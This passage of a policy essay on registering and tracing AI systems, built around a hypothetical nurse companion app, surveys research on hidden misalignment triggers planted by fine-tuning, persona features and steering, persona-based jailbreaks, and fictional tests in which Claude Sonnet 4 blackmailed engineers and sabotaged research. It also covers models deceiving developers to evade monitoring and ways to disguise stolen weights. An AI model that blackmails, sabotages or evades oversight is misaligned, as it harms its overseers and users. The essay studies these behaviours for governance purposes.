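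Dubiński and colleagues then showed that such a repair can hide the problem. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models passed the usual tests but still misbehaved when a prompt contained cues related to code, such as an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

Mixing good data with bad had the same result. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary prompts less than 0.4 percent of the time, even when insecure code made up 90 percent of its fine-tuning data. The rate rose to 25 percent when a system prompt asked for answers in a code template. With the same system prompt, it was 22.3 percent when insecure code made up only 20 percent of the data.

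In another experiment, the team trained GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

A deployer could also trigger such a fault with an innocent instruction. Some developers use "inoculation prompting", telling the model during training that a bad behaviour is acceptable in this exercise so that it does not adopt the behaviour generally. Dubiński and colleagues found that system prompts resembling the original instruction could bring the misbehaviour back, even when they meant the opposite. Training on the model's own answers, or on examples that included reasoning, reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

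These results strongly support testing a deployment with its real system prompt, tools and typical questions. They also show that such testing could fail, because the experimenters knew about the fish only from having put them there, whereas an inspector would have to guess which of countless topics might matter. The best clue is the fine-tuning data, which the EU's rules for general-purpose models don't require the nurse app's owner to describe. The experiments were small and deliberately artificial, so they don't show how often commercial models have hidden triggers, but real training data also mixes a few bad examples with many good ones.

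### Characters already in the weights

Wang and colleagues investigated why training a model on bad code can make it recommend robbing banks. They examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that breaks the activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as sarcasm.

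They ran the 44 test prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and ranked 2.1 million features by how much their activity had increased. They then raised the activity of each of the top 1,000 in the original model to see which made it misbehave, and kept the ten with the strongest effect. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text responds mainly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Raising it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and lowering it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned versions.

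This suggests that GPT-4o learned during its original training how different kinds of characters speak, including villains. Fine-tuning on bad code makes a villain character more active, since a villain is likely to write bad code, and the villain's other habits come with it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent. They searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found stories about villains and domination.

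On this account, weights and personas are compatible explanations. The developer's training put the villain into the weights, and the modifier's data made it prominent. Banning the nurse's name would leave the villain in the weights. Recalling the original weights would hold the developer responsible for a character that had not surfaced until the modifier trained the model badly.

The toxic persona feature might also work as an early warning. Its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others that Wang and colleagues examined. It rose clearly when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, a level at which ordinary tests still found nothing. But the researchers already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, and had a copy of the model from just before a short fine-tune. An inspector would often have neither advantage, and would also need access to the model's internals.

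### How to find and use a persona vector

A simpler method measures one trait at a time. At each layer, a model represents a token as a list of thousands of activations, and a persona vector is a list of the same length that corresponds to a trait. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), which presents a paper by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, describes an automated way to find one. A researcher names a trait, such as sycophancy (insincere flattery), and describes it in a sentence or two. Software writes some prompts that should bring out the trait and others that should bring out its opposite. The researcher then averages the model's activations over each group of responses and subtracts one average from the other:

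**v** = average with the trait − average without the trait

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this a difference in means. Much of what the two groups share, such as grammar, cancels out.

To check whether the trait is active in a conversation, the researcher multiplies each activation by the matching number in **v** and adds up the results. A high total means the activations point in the trait's direction. To change the behaviour, the researcher steers the model by adding a multiple of **v** to its activations while it runs. Chen and colleagues tested this on two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Steering with the "evil" vector made them talk about unethical acts, so the vector was a cause of the behaviour as well as a sign of it. The total rose before the model began its response, so it could serve as a warning.

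Subtracting the vector after a bad fine-tune reversed the change in personality but made the model less capable. Adding it during the fine-tune worked better, and Anthropic compares this to a vaccine. The researcher was already supplying the trait, so the model didn't need to adjust its own weights towards it to fit the data.

Screening training data may be more useful to regulators. The vectors predicted well which datasets would produce which traits, and they identified harmful examples that another language model had failed to flag. Training on one dataset of wrong answers to maths problems made models more evil, more sycophantic and more likely to invent facts. The nurse app's owner could check its medical dialogues this way before training on them, and a regulator could ask to see the result.

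*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that when researchers re-extracted the vectors from a model playing different personas, the same trait, such as assertiveness, was represented differently inside the model for each. Probes developed on the standard assistant may therefore work less well on other characters. An inspector who calibrated a flattery test on the developer's assistant could get a misleading reading for the nurse, and so would have to validate the test for each character.

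### The assistant axis

Most chatbots have a default persona, the helpful assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) compares this persona with the other characters a model can play. The researchers instructed three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 roles, from "reviewer" to "ghost", and collected 1,200 responses for each role. They used the average activations for each role as its position. The roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the assistant. Subtracting the average position of the roles from that of the default assistant gives a single direction, which the researchers named the assistant axis.

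Adopting a different persona can make a model much more likely to comply with harmful requests, even though its weights stay the same. In one study, harmful requests succeeded between 0.5 and 4.5 percent of the time when researchers simply asked, and between 65.3 and 88.5 percent of the time when they first told the model to adopt a persona likely to comply.

A model can move along the axis during ordinary conversation, without an attack. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, lasting up to 15 turns. The assistant stayed close to its usual position during coding and writing, but drifted away when the user discussed emotional problems or pressed it about its own nature. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama ended up encouraging thoughts of suicide. A regulator who tests a companion app with single questions,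 or with requests for help with spreadsheets, would miss this drift. It would be better to run long conversations with simulated vulnerable users, since companion laws are meant to protect vulnerable people.

The researchers also tried a remedy, called activation capping. At chosen layers, software replaces the activations **h** with

**h** − **v** × min(**h**·**v** − τ, 0)

where **v** is the assistant axis, **h**·**v** is the model's current position along it and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 10 and the model is at 12, the formula changes nothing. If the model has fallen to 7, the formula adds three units of **v**, which brings it back to 10. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful responses to the persona attacks by nearly 60 percent without lowering scores on tests of ability.

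A law that required a cap or limited drift could miss harmful behaviour and flag harmless behaviour, because the axis measures distance from the assistant, which is only loosely related to danger. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far away, but the demon gave more harmful responses. In Qwen, "pirate" was among the roles least like the assistant, while professional roles such as "lawyer" were close to it. The nurse app's pirate would therefore probably set off the alarm, while the nurse probably would not, despite her bad advice. A cap also requires control over the model's internals, so a company that rents a model through an API couldn't install one. None of the three models was a frontier model or used extended reasoning, so the results may not transfer to the most widely used products.

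### What an instance carries with it

Drift makes the same product behave differently in two conversations, and part of the difference lies in each instance's stored intermediate results. Beckmann and Butlin tested this with Qwen 3 32B, using a conversation in which the model had come to describe itself as conscious. They edited only the stored results for the model's earlier replies, moving them towards the assistant end of the axis, and left the transcript unchanged. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times without the edit and a language model all ten times with it.

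This was a small experiment on one model, but it suggests that investigators can learn little about a conversation that has already drifted by testing a fresh one. But if the company has kept the transcript and the exact weights, an investigator could rebuild the conversation and examine the nurse as she was when she gave the advice. A rule on logging should therefore also require the company to record which version of the weights it used.

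### When character training carries over

Developers try to make good behaviour hold everywhere by training a character. Anthropic's results with this include failures. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) mainly covers work with Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model that, in fictional tests, sometimes blackmailed engineers, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The model's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, and its effects had not carried over to situations where the model used tools and acted on its own.

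Training directly on about 10,000 examples in which the AI behaved well in similar dilemmas reduced the misalignment rate only from 22 percent to 15 percent. When the examples also explained why the AI behaved well, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and it fell to about 1 percent with nearly three times as much data.

A much smaller dataset worked equally well. It consisted of conversations in which a user had an ethical problem and the AI, which faced no dilemma itself, gave thoughtful advice based on Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes Claude's intended character. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment than the models trained directly on the test dilemmas. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 percent to 19 percent.

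A test can mislead when a model has been trained on similar cases. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in a blackmail test, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on such dilemmas. Regulators should therefore keep some tests secret and ask developers whether they have trained on anything resembling the public ones.

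Earlier training can also affect a model's values. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a model spec before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which spec the documents described. An auditor who inspected only the final stage of training could not explain the difference.

The most direct evidence on personas comes from a test about sabotaging cancer research, in which Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the scenario called the AI Claude than when it used another name chosen at random. Kutasov and colleagues think that under another name the model partly dropped the character Anthropic had trained and drew on the AIs of science fiction instead. None of the nurse app's six characters has the name of the developer's assistant, so if names affect the developer's model in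 the same way, its safety results describe a character that the app's users never talk to.

The result comes from one older model in fictional scenarios, and misalignment was still quite high under the name Claude, so it is not enough to conclude that renaming a product always makes it less safe. But rerunning a developer's standard tests under each name a deployer plans to use takes almost no effort.

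### Five answers to which AI it is

Philosophers are asking a related question about which parts of this activity belong to the same mind, if there is a mind at all. The five candidates Beckmann and Butlin compare include the physical instance, which is a piece of hardware running the model, and the virtual instance, which is a running copy of the model, whatever hardware it uses. Two others are based on "persona regions", stable areas of the model's internal activity that correspond to a coherent character. The instance-persona view divides a conversation whenever the model moves from one region to another. The model-persona view counts every appearance of a region as the same mind, across all conversations with the same model.

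| Candidate | Number in the nurse app | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One | It behaves very differently in different conversations |
| Physical instance | Depends on the servers | One conversation can cross several machines, and one chip can serve several conversations |
| Virtual instance | 40,000 | Its character can change completely partway through |
| Instance-persona | At least 40,000, and more if any drift far enough | A new mind would begin with its predecessor's memories |
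| Model-persona | Perhaps one, perhaps several | Its conversations share no memories and may hold contradictory beliefs |

Beckmann and Butlin think the virtual instance and the two persona views are the serious contenders. In favour of the virtual instance, they argue that later predictions draw a lot of information from earlier ones, including something like plans. When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet, a feature for the final word, "rabbit", was active before the second line began. If a service switches to a different model mid-conversation, the new model reads the transcript but doesn't inherit those plans, so they would count it as a new mind. David Chalmers prefers to say that one "thread" continues through the switch.

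The persona views are attractive because they pick out things with consistent values, which neither a whole model nor a long conversation reliably has. Research that Beckmann and Butlin cite found an internal measure of how much a model favours a task. The measure was low for writing a phishing email when the model acted as the assistant, and high when it acted as an evil persona. If goals change with the persona in this way, then under thick identity, the proposal to sort AI agents by their goals, two agents with identical weights may need separate treatment, and one agent may need different treatment at different times.

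Beckmann and Butlin's definition of "persona" poses a problem for a legislator who takes this as support for registering personas. They mean a deep and stable profile, and they find partial evidence for only three: the assistant, the evil persona and one that claims to be conscious. Most characters are shallower roles. For example, a helpful assistant playing the villain Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, whereas a model that has taken on the character more deeply does not. The nurse, the pirate and the other four could therefore all be one assistant playing different roles, even though the law on protected titles would treat the nurse very differently from the pirate. It is also uncertain whether persona regions have clear edges, and most of the evidence on how characters are arranged comes from one study of three mid-sized models.

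*The Artificial Self* (Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues, 2026), as described in Loi's *This Is So Claude!* (2026), distinguishes six coherent ways to draw the boundary of an AI: the weights, the instance, a collective of instances, a lineage of models, the character, and the whole system with its tools and memory. The paper's experiments tested whether models can adopt each of these as their own identity and whether doing so affects their behaviour. Loi points out that a model's adopting a boundary doesn't make it the true one. A court would be wrong to settle the matter by asking the chatbot, particularly if the deployer's system prompt can influence the answer.

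### Recognising a character

Loi's own argument starts from users who read an unfamiliar text and think that it is "so Claude". They may be recognising a real, consistent way of picking out what matters in a question and responding to it, but this is different from identifying an individual. A listener can tell that a guitar solo is in David Gilmour's style even when someone else plays it. Similarly, another model or a human parodist can sound like Claude, and Claude can sound like someone else when instructed to. The same character can therefore appear in several systems, and a system can lose its character partway through a conversation.

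Loi proposes testing whether the recognition is genuine. Researchers would remove the brand name and well-known catchphrases from unfamiliar responses, and judges would then rate them without knowing their source. Nobody has yet reported results from such a test for Claude. The test would also suit people who say that a company has taken away their companion, as GPT-4o's users did, because it could show whether a replacement had kept the character they cared about.

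Even a perfect score would not be enough for a court to establish who was responsible. In the home-network story, an agent that called itself Claude authorised one of the routes, and nobody admitted to running the agent. If an expert witness had testified that its messages were unmistakably Claude-like, that would have shown only that Claude or a good imitation wrote them, and investigators would still have had no defendant.

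The experiments give good reason to think that personas cause behaviour, since behaviour changes when researchers raise or lower a persona feature. The law can make use of a cause even if it lacks clear boundaries. Drunkenness causes road accidents, for example, and police can measure it and prosecute people who drive above a limit. They don't have to decide whether a driver's drunkenness tonight is the same one as last week's, because the duty falls on the driver. A legislature could likewise treat a persona as a condition that inspectors can test for and companies must control.

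## Whether the regulated unit can be registered and traced

Before inspectors can test the nurse app, they have to know that it exists, who runs it and which model it uses. If the fault lies in the weights, they also have to find every other product that uses those weights. Governments usually keep a register for this purpose, as they do for cars and aircraft. Several AI registers now exist or are planned, but they record different things. An entry is useful only if it still refers to the same thing after an update and an impostor can't use its name.

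### Systems in the EU database

The AI Act provides for a central database of high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a provider must register before putting a system on the market, and fills in one form per system. The form, set out in the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, requires the provider's name, the system's trade name and any other "unambiguous reference" that makes it traceable. It also covers the system's purpose, the data it uses, its basic logic, the countries where it is available and whether the provider has recalled it, but it has no field for the underlying model.

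A product that ranks job applicants might run on the same weights as the nurse app. It would have an entry in the database, but the entry wouldn't have to mention the weights, so an authority that found a flaw in them could not use the database to find the product.

The nurse app itself would probably not appear in the register. Providers register only systems listed in Annex III, and a chat companion isn't one of them. Selling the app as a diagnostic tool probably wouldn't change that, because the registration duty doesn't cover medical devices or other Annex I products.

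Public authorities that use a registered system must file their own entry that links to the provider's. This is the most useful part of the design, because after a recall anyone could look up which public bodies had been using the system. Private employers have no such duty. Under the European Commission's *Article 71*, entries will be public and machine-readable, except for some in security-related areas.

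Providers have to keep their entries up to date, but the form has no test for when a changed system needs a new entry. If a substantial modification led to a new assessment, the provider would presumably file new documents. An owner who rewrites a system prompt every week could keep the same entry for years.

Henning (2026), in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, reports that the Commission has delayed the EU database for high-risk AI systems until the second half of 2027. The 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties but did not change the separate article on registration. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* therefore treats the registration duty as formally applicable since 2 August 2026. Companies may already be required to register in a database that the Commission hasn't finished.

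A trial version of the register is online. The European Commission's *High-risk AI systems* page lists 23 entries, with numbers such as HRAIS-237084. They look like test data, and one is described as "TESTING DATA", so probably none are genuine. On the companion page, *Deployments*, a product called VisionAI 3000 appears under six different users.

### Models notified to the Commission

The EU handles the largest general-purpose models separately. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition for systemic risk, or of learning that its model will meet it. The Commission can therefore be notified before training ends. The provider may argue that its model is an exception. If the Commission discovers a model it was not notified about, it can designate it as posing systemic risk.

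One notification can cover many versions of a model. An earlier draft of the Commission's guidelines would have allowed a developer's changes to its own model to count as a new model, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The final text dropped that provision. This spares developers from filing repeated notifications, but versions that behave quite differently, as successive updates of GPT-4o did, can share one entry.

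A recall would make the gap obvious. On 11 September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman publicly mentioned the Commission's power to recall models. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU. An order to recall "the model" would have to specify whether it covered one faulty update or every update.

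The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, though it may withhold trade secrets. There appears to be no public count of notifications. Officials may know much more than they publish, since the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions.

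### China's filings

China has run public registers for longer. Under its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, a provider whose service can influence public opinion or mobilise people must file the algorithm's type, its field of use and a self-assessment within ten working days of starting the service. The provider must report any change within ten working days. The public can see the algorithm's name, the company, the product and a filing number.

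In China, generative AI services that can influence opinion need a filing of their own, which comes with a security assessment. An app that only calls a model someone else has filed needs a lighter registration with a provincial office. Since 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China has also told apps to display the name and filing number of the model they use. The EU form lacks this link between app and model. If Chinese inspectors found a fault in a filed model, they could at least search for apps that displayed its number.

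| Register | What one entry covers | What requires a new or changed entry | What the public sees | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU database | A high-risk system | A new system, or a change in the registered details | Most of each entry | Only test data so far |
| EU notification | A general-purpose model with systemic risk | A new model, but not the developer's later updates | A list, limited by trade secrets | No public count |
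| China, algorithms | An algorithm used in a service | A new service, or a change in the filed details | Algorithm, company, product and number | Thousands |
| China, generative AI | A public service, or an app that calls one | The launch of a service or app | Names, companies and numbers | 302 services and 105 apps at the end of 2024, and more since |

The Chinese filings serve a government that wants to control what people read, so the number of filings is poor evidence about safety. But they show that a state can make hundreds of companies register generative AI products without first settling what an AI is. China chose the public service as the unit to register and gave each one a filing number.

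### Proposals for national model registries

In the United States, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly argued in a 2023 Carnegie Endowment essay, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, that the government needed to know which large models existed. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues designed such a registry in *AI Model Registries* (2024). Developers of frontier models would report each model's architecture and size, and the computing and data used to train it, with protection for commercially sensitive details. The main penalty for not registering a model would be its exclusion from use by other businesses, which would have to use only registered models where feasible.

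Exclusion is a sensible sanction because a cloud company or a bank can look up a registration number far more easily than an inspector can find an unregistered model. But the customer needs a way to tell whether the model on offer is the registered one, and whoever runs a registry of large models would also have to decide how to treat the thousands of variants that people make from them.

### File hashes and declared parents

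The simplest identifier for a set of weights is a hash, a short code that a standard formula computes from a file's contents. The widely used SHA-256 formula gives a 64-character code for a file of any size. Two different files will practically never get the same code, so anyone who has a file and the registered hash can check whether they match exactly.

Hashes would be very useful in logs, where a single line could record exactly which weights produced the nurse's conversation.

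File hashes are much worse at tracing a model's descent than at identifying exact copies. Changing one weight out of a trillion produces an unrelated hash, as does saving the same numbers in a different file format, so someone could disguise a stolen model in minutes without affecting its behaviour. Hashes can also miss changes in behaviour. If a company trains a small add-on and leaves the original file untouched, the original's hash still matches although the product behaves differently. A register would need hashes for the add-on and the system prompt as well.

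Model-sharing sites rely on uploaders to declare where a model came from. On Hugging Face, the largest of these sites, an uploader can name the parent model and state whether the new one is a fine-tune, an add-on, a merger of several models or a compressed copy. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used this kind of record to study family trees among 1.86 million models. The declarations are easy to search, but an uploader can leave the field blank or name the wrong parent. The nurse app's owner never published its variant, so it has made no declaration.

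### Testing whether one model descends from another

Comparing two models' weights can show whether one was derived from the other, without relying on anyone's honesty. Training starts from random numbers, and traces of them survive fine-tuning, so a variant's weights resemble its parent's. Models trained separately have unrelated weights, even if they learned from the same text.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test, with a known error rate, for whether two models are related. Many units inside a model can swap places without changing its answers. The researchers make a number of reshuffled copies of one model, say 99, and measure how closely the original and each copy match the other model. If the two models are unrelated, the original is no more likely than any copy to be the closest match, so it would come first only about once in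 100 tries. The researchers ran their tests on all 210 pairs among 21 open models and correctly identified every related pair.

A thief could defeat that version by shuffling the stolen model's units. A second test therefore starts by matching the corresponding units in the two models. It has no exact error rate, but it still worked when models were deliberately disguised. It could also identify which parts of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had reused in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

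Both tests need the weights of both models. An authority could demand them from the nurse app's owner, but a rival developer could not. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs only the models' answers. It checks whether a suspect agrees with its supposed parent more often than unrelated models do. In trials on more than 600 models, 90 to 95 percent of the models it flagged were descendants, and it caught 80 to 90 percent of all descendants. The largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, while the nurse app's model has a trillion.

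These rates are good enough to start an inquiry but not to settle a case. A flag would be even weaker evidence in a wide search. Suppose an authority screened 100,000 models for 100 hidden variants, with a test that caught 85 percent of them and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest. It would find 85 variants and flag 999 unrelated models. It could then request the weights of all 1,084 and run the stronger test, which is manageable if it has the power to request them.

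Distilled models are harder to trace. A model trained from scratch on another model's answers starts from its own random weights, so a test for shared starting weights should treat the two as unrelated. Comparing their answers might reveal a resemblance, but it could not easily show whether the model was trained on the other's answers or on similar data.

Similar methods can check whether a company is running the model it names. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights Meta had published. Eleven of the services gave a different pattern of answers. The cause could be compression or a software error as easily as deceit, but users were not getting quite the model the service named. In trials with known alterations, the test typically caught about 77 percent of them, using an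 average of ten answers per prompt. A regulator could run spot checks like this on registered deployments quite cheaply.

### Identifiers for running agents

Weights and deployments last long enough for an official to register them, but a running instance may last only four seconds. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) nevertheless proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* that each instance should carry an identifier, which anyone dealing with the instance could use to look up information about it. They compare this to aviation, where an identifier picks out one particular Boeing 747 and also leads to information about all 747s. An AI's identifier could likewise lead to its safety certificates, past incidents and a contact who can shut it down.

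They think identifiers make most sense where an AI can have large effects, such as by moving money or contacting people. By that standard, most of the nurse app's 40,000 conversations wouldn't need one, but an agent that booked appointments or paid for them would. Arbel and colleagues accept that identifier schemes could provide thin identity, meaning a link to a responsible human, but not thick identity.

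Engineers have since built much of the technology needed to register and trace agents. The Agent2Agent Protocol standardises how agents communicate and includes an "agent card" that describes an agent to others. OAuth, the system behind many "log in with" buttons, issues limited permissions that can expire. SPIFFE gives running programs identity documents that are usually short-lived. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) proposed adding a credential that shows which user has delegated a task to which agent, and with what limits.

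*Law at the Speed of AI*, a November 2026 proposal by Blycha, Myint and colleagues, argues that these tools stop at technical permission. They can establish that an agent exists and that someone authorised it, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether whoever granted the authority had the right to do so. Blycha and colleagues would register each AI system as a legal object tied to at least one identified legal person. Rules written in a form that software can evaluate would travel with the system and apply at the moment it acts. Its authority could lapse or be revoked, which they call a "legal kill switch".

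An example shows how a scheme of this general kind could work. Suppose the nurse app's owner adds an agent that books medical appointments.

1. **Registration.** The company proves its identity and registers the agent. The entry lists the weights' hash, the clinics the agent may contact and a spending limit of $50. It also holds a public key, while the company keeps the matching secret key.
2. **Action.** A user asks for an appointment. The company starts an instance and signs a credential for it, naming the user's request, the permissions and an expiry time 15 minutes away. The instance sends this to a clinic with the booking.
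3. **Check.** The clinic's software looks up the public key, confirms the signature, and checks the limit, the expiry time and whether anyone has revoked the registration. It keeps a record and accepts the booking.
4. **Expiry.** After 15 minutes the credential is worthless, even if someone has stolen it. The record stays.

The register needs only one entry for all the copies, because the company signs the short-lived credentials itself. That also keeps each user's medical business out of a government database. If the agent were faulty, revoking the entry would make every copy's credential useless the next time clinics checked.

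Revoking an agent's credential removes its authority with anyone who checks, but the copies can keep running and deal with anyone who doesn't. A valid signature proves that somebody with access to the company's key approved the credential, not that the weights are the ones on file. An algorithmic corporation's certificate would prove no more than that. This may be enough for liability, because the company has accepted responsibility for whatever uses its key.

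In the home-network story, the agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" would have needed such a signature. A signature would have led investigators to a company, and a missing one would have given the other agents a reason to refuse the route.

Blycha and colleagues leave the counting problem unsolved. They define an agent to include both a copy that an agent makes of itself and a system of several agents acting together, so the 18 copies of Claude could be 18 agents, one agent, or both at once. This would be manageable if every registry entry named the same responsible company, but the registry would need a rule for copies that served different owners. The proposal is also untested, and it lists as open questions who should govern the registry, what attacks it must withstand and whether it works in practice.

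### Which names hold

| Target | Can it have a unique name? | Does the name survive change? | Can anyone detect a false name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, a hash | No, any change breaks it | Yes with the file; otherwise only by statistical tests |
| Variant | Yes, its own hash, but its parent needs a separate record | No, though traces of the parent usually survive | A false parent, usually, if the tester has both sets of weights |
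| Deployment | Yes, a registration number | Yes, even if the owner replaces everything inside | The owner is easy to check; the contents need spot checks |
| Running instance | Yes, a signed credential | It only has to last for the task | Yes, if the other party checks the signature |
| Persona | No, anyone can reuse a name or prompt | The name can, as Alexa's did when Claude replaced the technology behind it | Not reliably |

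A hash of a model's weights changes whenever the weights do, so it can't track the model over time, while a deployment's number stays the same even when the product has changed considerably. A registry could address both problems by recording them together. Whenever the owner changed the weights, the deployment's entry would keep its number and gain a dated line with the new hashes and the name of the parent model. An authority could then search by parent model and find both the nurse app and the applicant-ranking product.

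The EU could do this with little more than an extra field on the form and a duty to update it. The field could be visible only to authorities, since companies might object to revealing their suppliers. The field would help investigators most if incident reports used the same numbers.

Personas are the hardest of the three to register and trace. A register could list the characters that a deployment offers, and a licensing board could search it for characters presented as nurses or doctors. But the list would describe the product, and it would be out of date as soon as a user wrote a new character.

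### Who would stay outside

Many AIs would have no entry under any of these schemes. The EU database leaves out products that are not high-risk, which is most of them. An open model on somebody's own computer has no provider watching it, and its user may have no reason to register, or may avoid registering in order to hide a crime. Blycha and colleagues also worry about agents that copy themselves without permission, and cite an October 2026 Anthropic report on whether models could do this without access to a data centre.

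One proposal is for organisations to admit only registered agents. This could work well where a few institutions control access, as banks and large clinics do. An unregistered agent could still run, but it would have trouble opening an account. The rule would also hinder harmless people, such as a student whose home-made agent couldn't book a train ticket, so registration would have to be cheap and quick.

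Unregistered agents are also hard to refuse if they don't identify themselves as agents. Many now use an ordinary web browser and log in with their owner's password, so to the website they look like the customer. To enforce the rule, a bank would first have to work out which logins came from agents.

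## What incident reports name as the thing that failed

A register is useful after an accident only if investigators can use the accident report to find the right entry. If the report in the nurse example named only the developer's model, investigators would examine weights that may have nothing wrong with them. If it named only the app, it would not lead them to other products built on the same weights. California, New York and the EU have laws on reporting serious AI failures, but these laws differ a good deal in what a company has to identify.

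### Critical safety incidents in California and New York

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" involving their frontier models. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds:

- Someone accesses, alters or takes a model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident of a listed type, such as help with a biological weapon.
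- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to bring out such deception doesn't count.

The first kind leaves out a theft that has not injured anyone. If a spy service copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report it, even though nobody could get the copy back and injuries might follow a year later. The act's whistleblower chapter has a wider definition that includes damage to property, but it only helps to decide which employees the act protects.

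Deception is the only kind of incident that requires no actual harm. The definition refers to a model, but a running instance does the deceiving. If one instance in 40,000 got around its monitoring, the developer would have to judge whether the weights or one strange conversation caused this before estimating how much the risk had grown.

A developer has 15 days from discovery to report an incident to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal that the public can also use. The statute requires the reporting channel to collect the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of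 a model. It doesn't require the model's name, version or system prompt, though the office could ask for more than the statute requires.

The governor signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four kinds of incident and four required fields as California's law. Its definition of a frontier model also matches California's and leaves out the clause on distilled models that legislators had passed in June 2025. Its deadline is much shorter than California's, at 72 hours from when the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

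In a December 2025 memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Governor Hochul planned to address incident reports about modified frontier models. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, took the memo to mean that companies could hedge about their liability when they reported. The RAISE Act's final reporting section does not mention modified models. Another section lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible, but the official who reads the report may still not learn whether the failure involved the developer's own weights or a customer's variant.

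The public won't see these reports in either state. In California they go to officials and legislators, and companies' trade secrets may be redacted, according to CalMatters (2025). California's first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027 and New York's a year later, and the information in both will be anonymised and aggregated. A company that licenses a model could not tell from such a summary whether its supplier had reported a fault.

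Neither state would receive a report about the nurse, because one injured user does not count as a catastrophe, nobody lost control of a model, and the app's owner is not a frontier developer.

### The EU form for high-risk systems

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, which are those that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers normally report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. According to the law firm Orrick, the report now goes to the AI Office when the same company made both the system and the general-purpose model inside it.

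This duty may not cover any systems yet. The 2026 amendment postpones the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 73, which sets the duty, is in a different chapter and appears to have kept its original date of August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so a provider could reasonably argue that it has no high-risk system to report on.

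In September 2025, the European Commission published draft guidance and a draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025). The form appears to be adapted from one for physical products. It has boxes for a serial number, a batch number and a firmware version, and one box still refers to the "manufacturer". The "Model" box sits beside the catalogue number and probably means the product model. The form has no box for the underlying AI model, the fine-tune, the system prompt or the tools.

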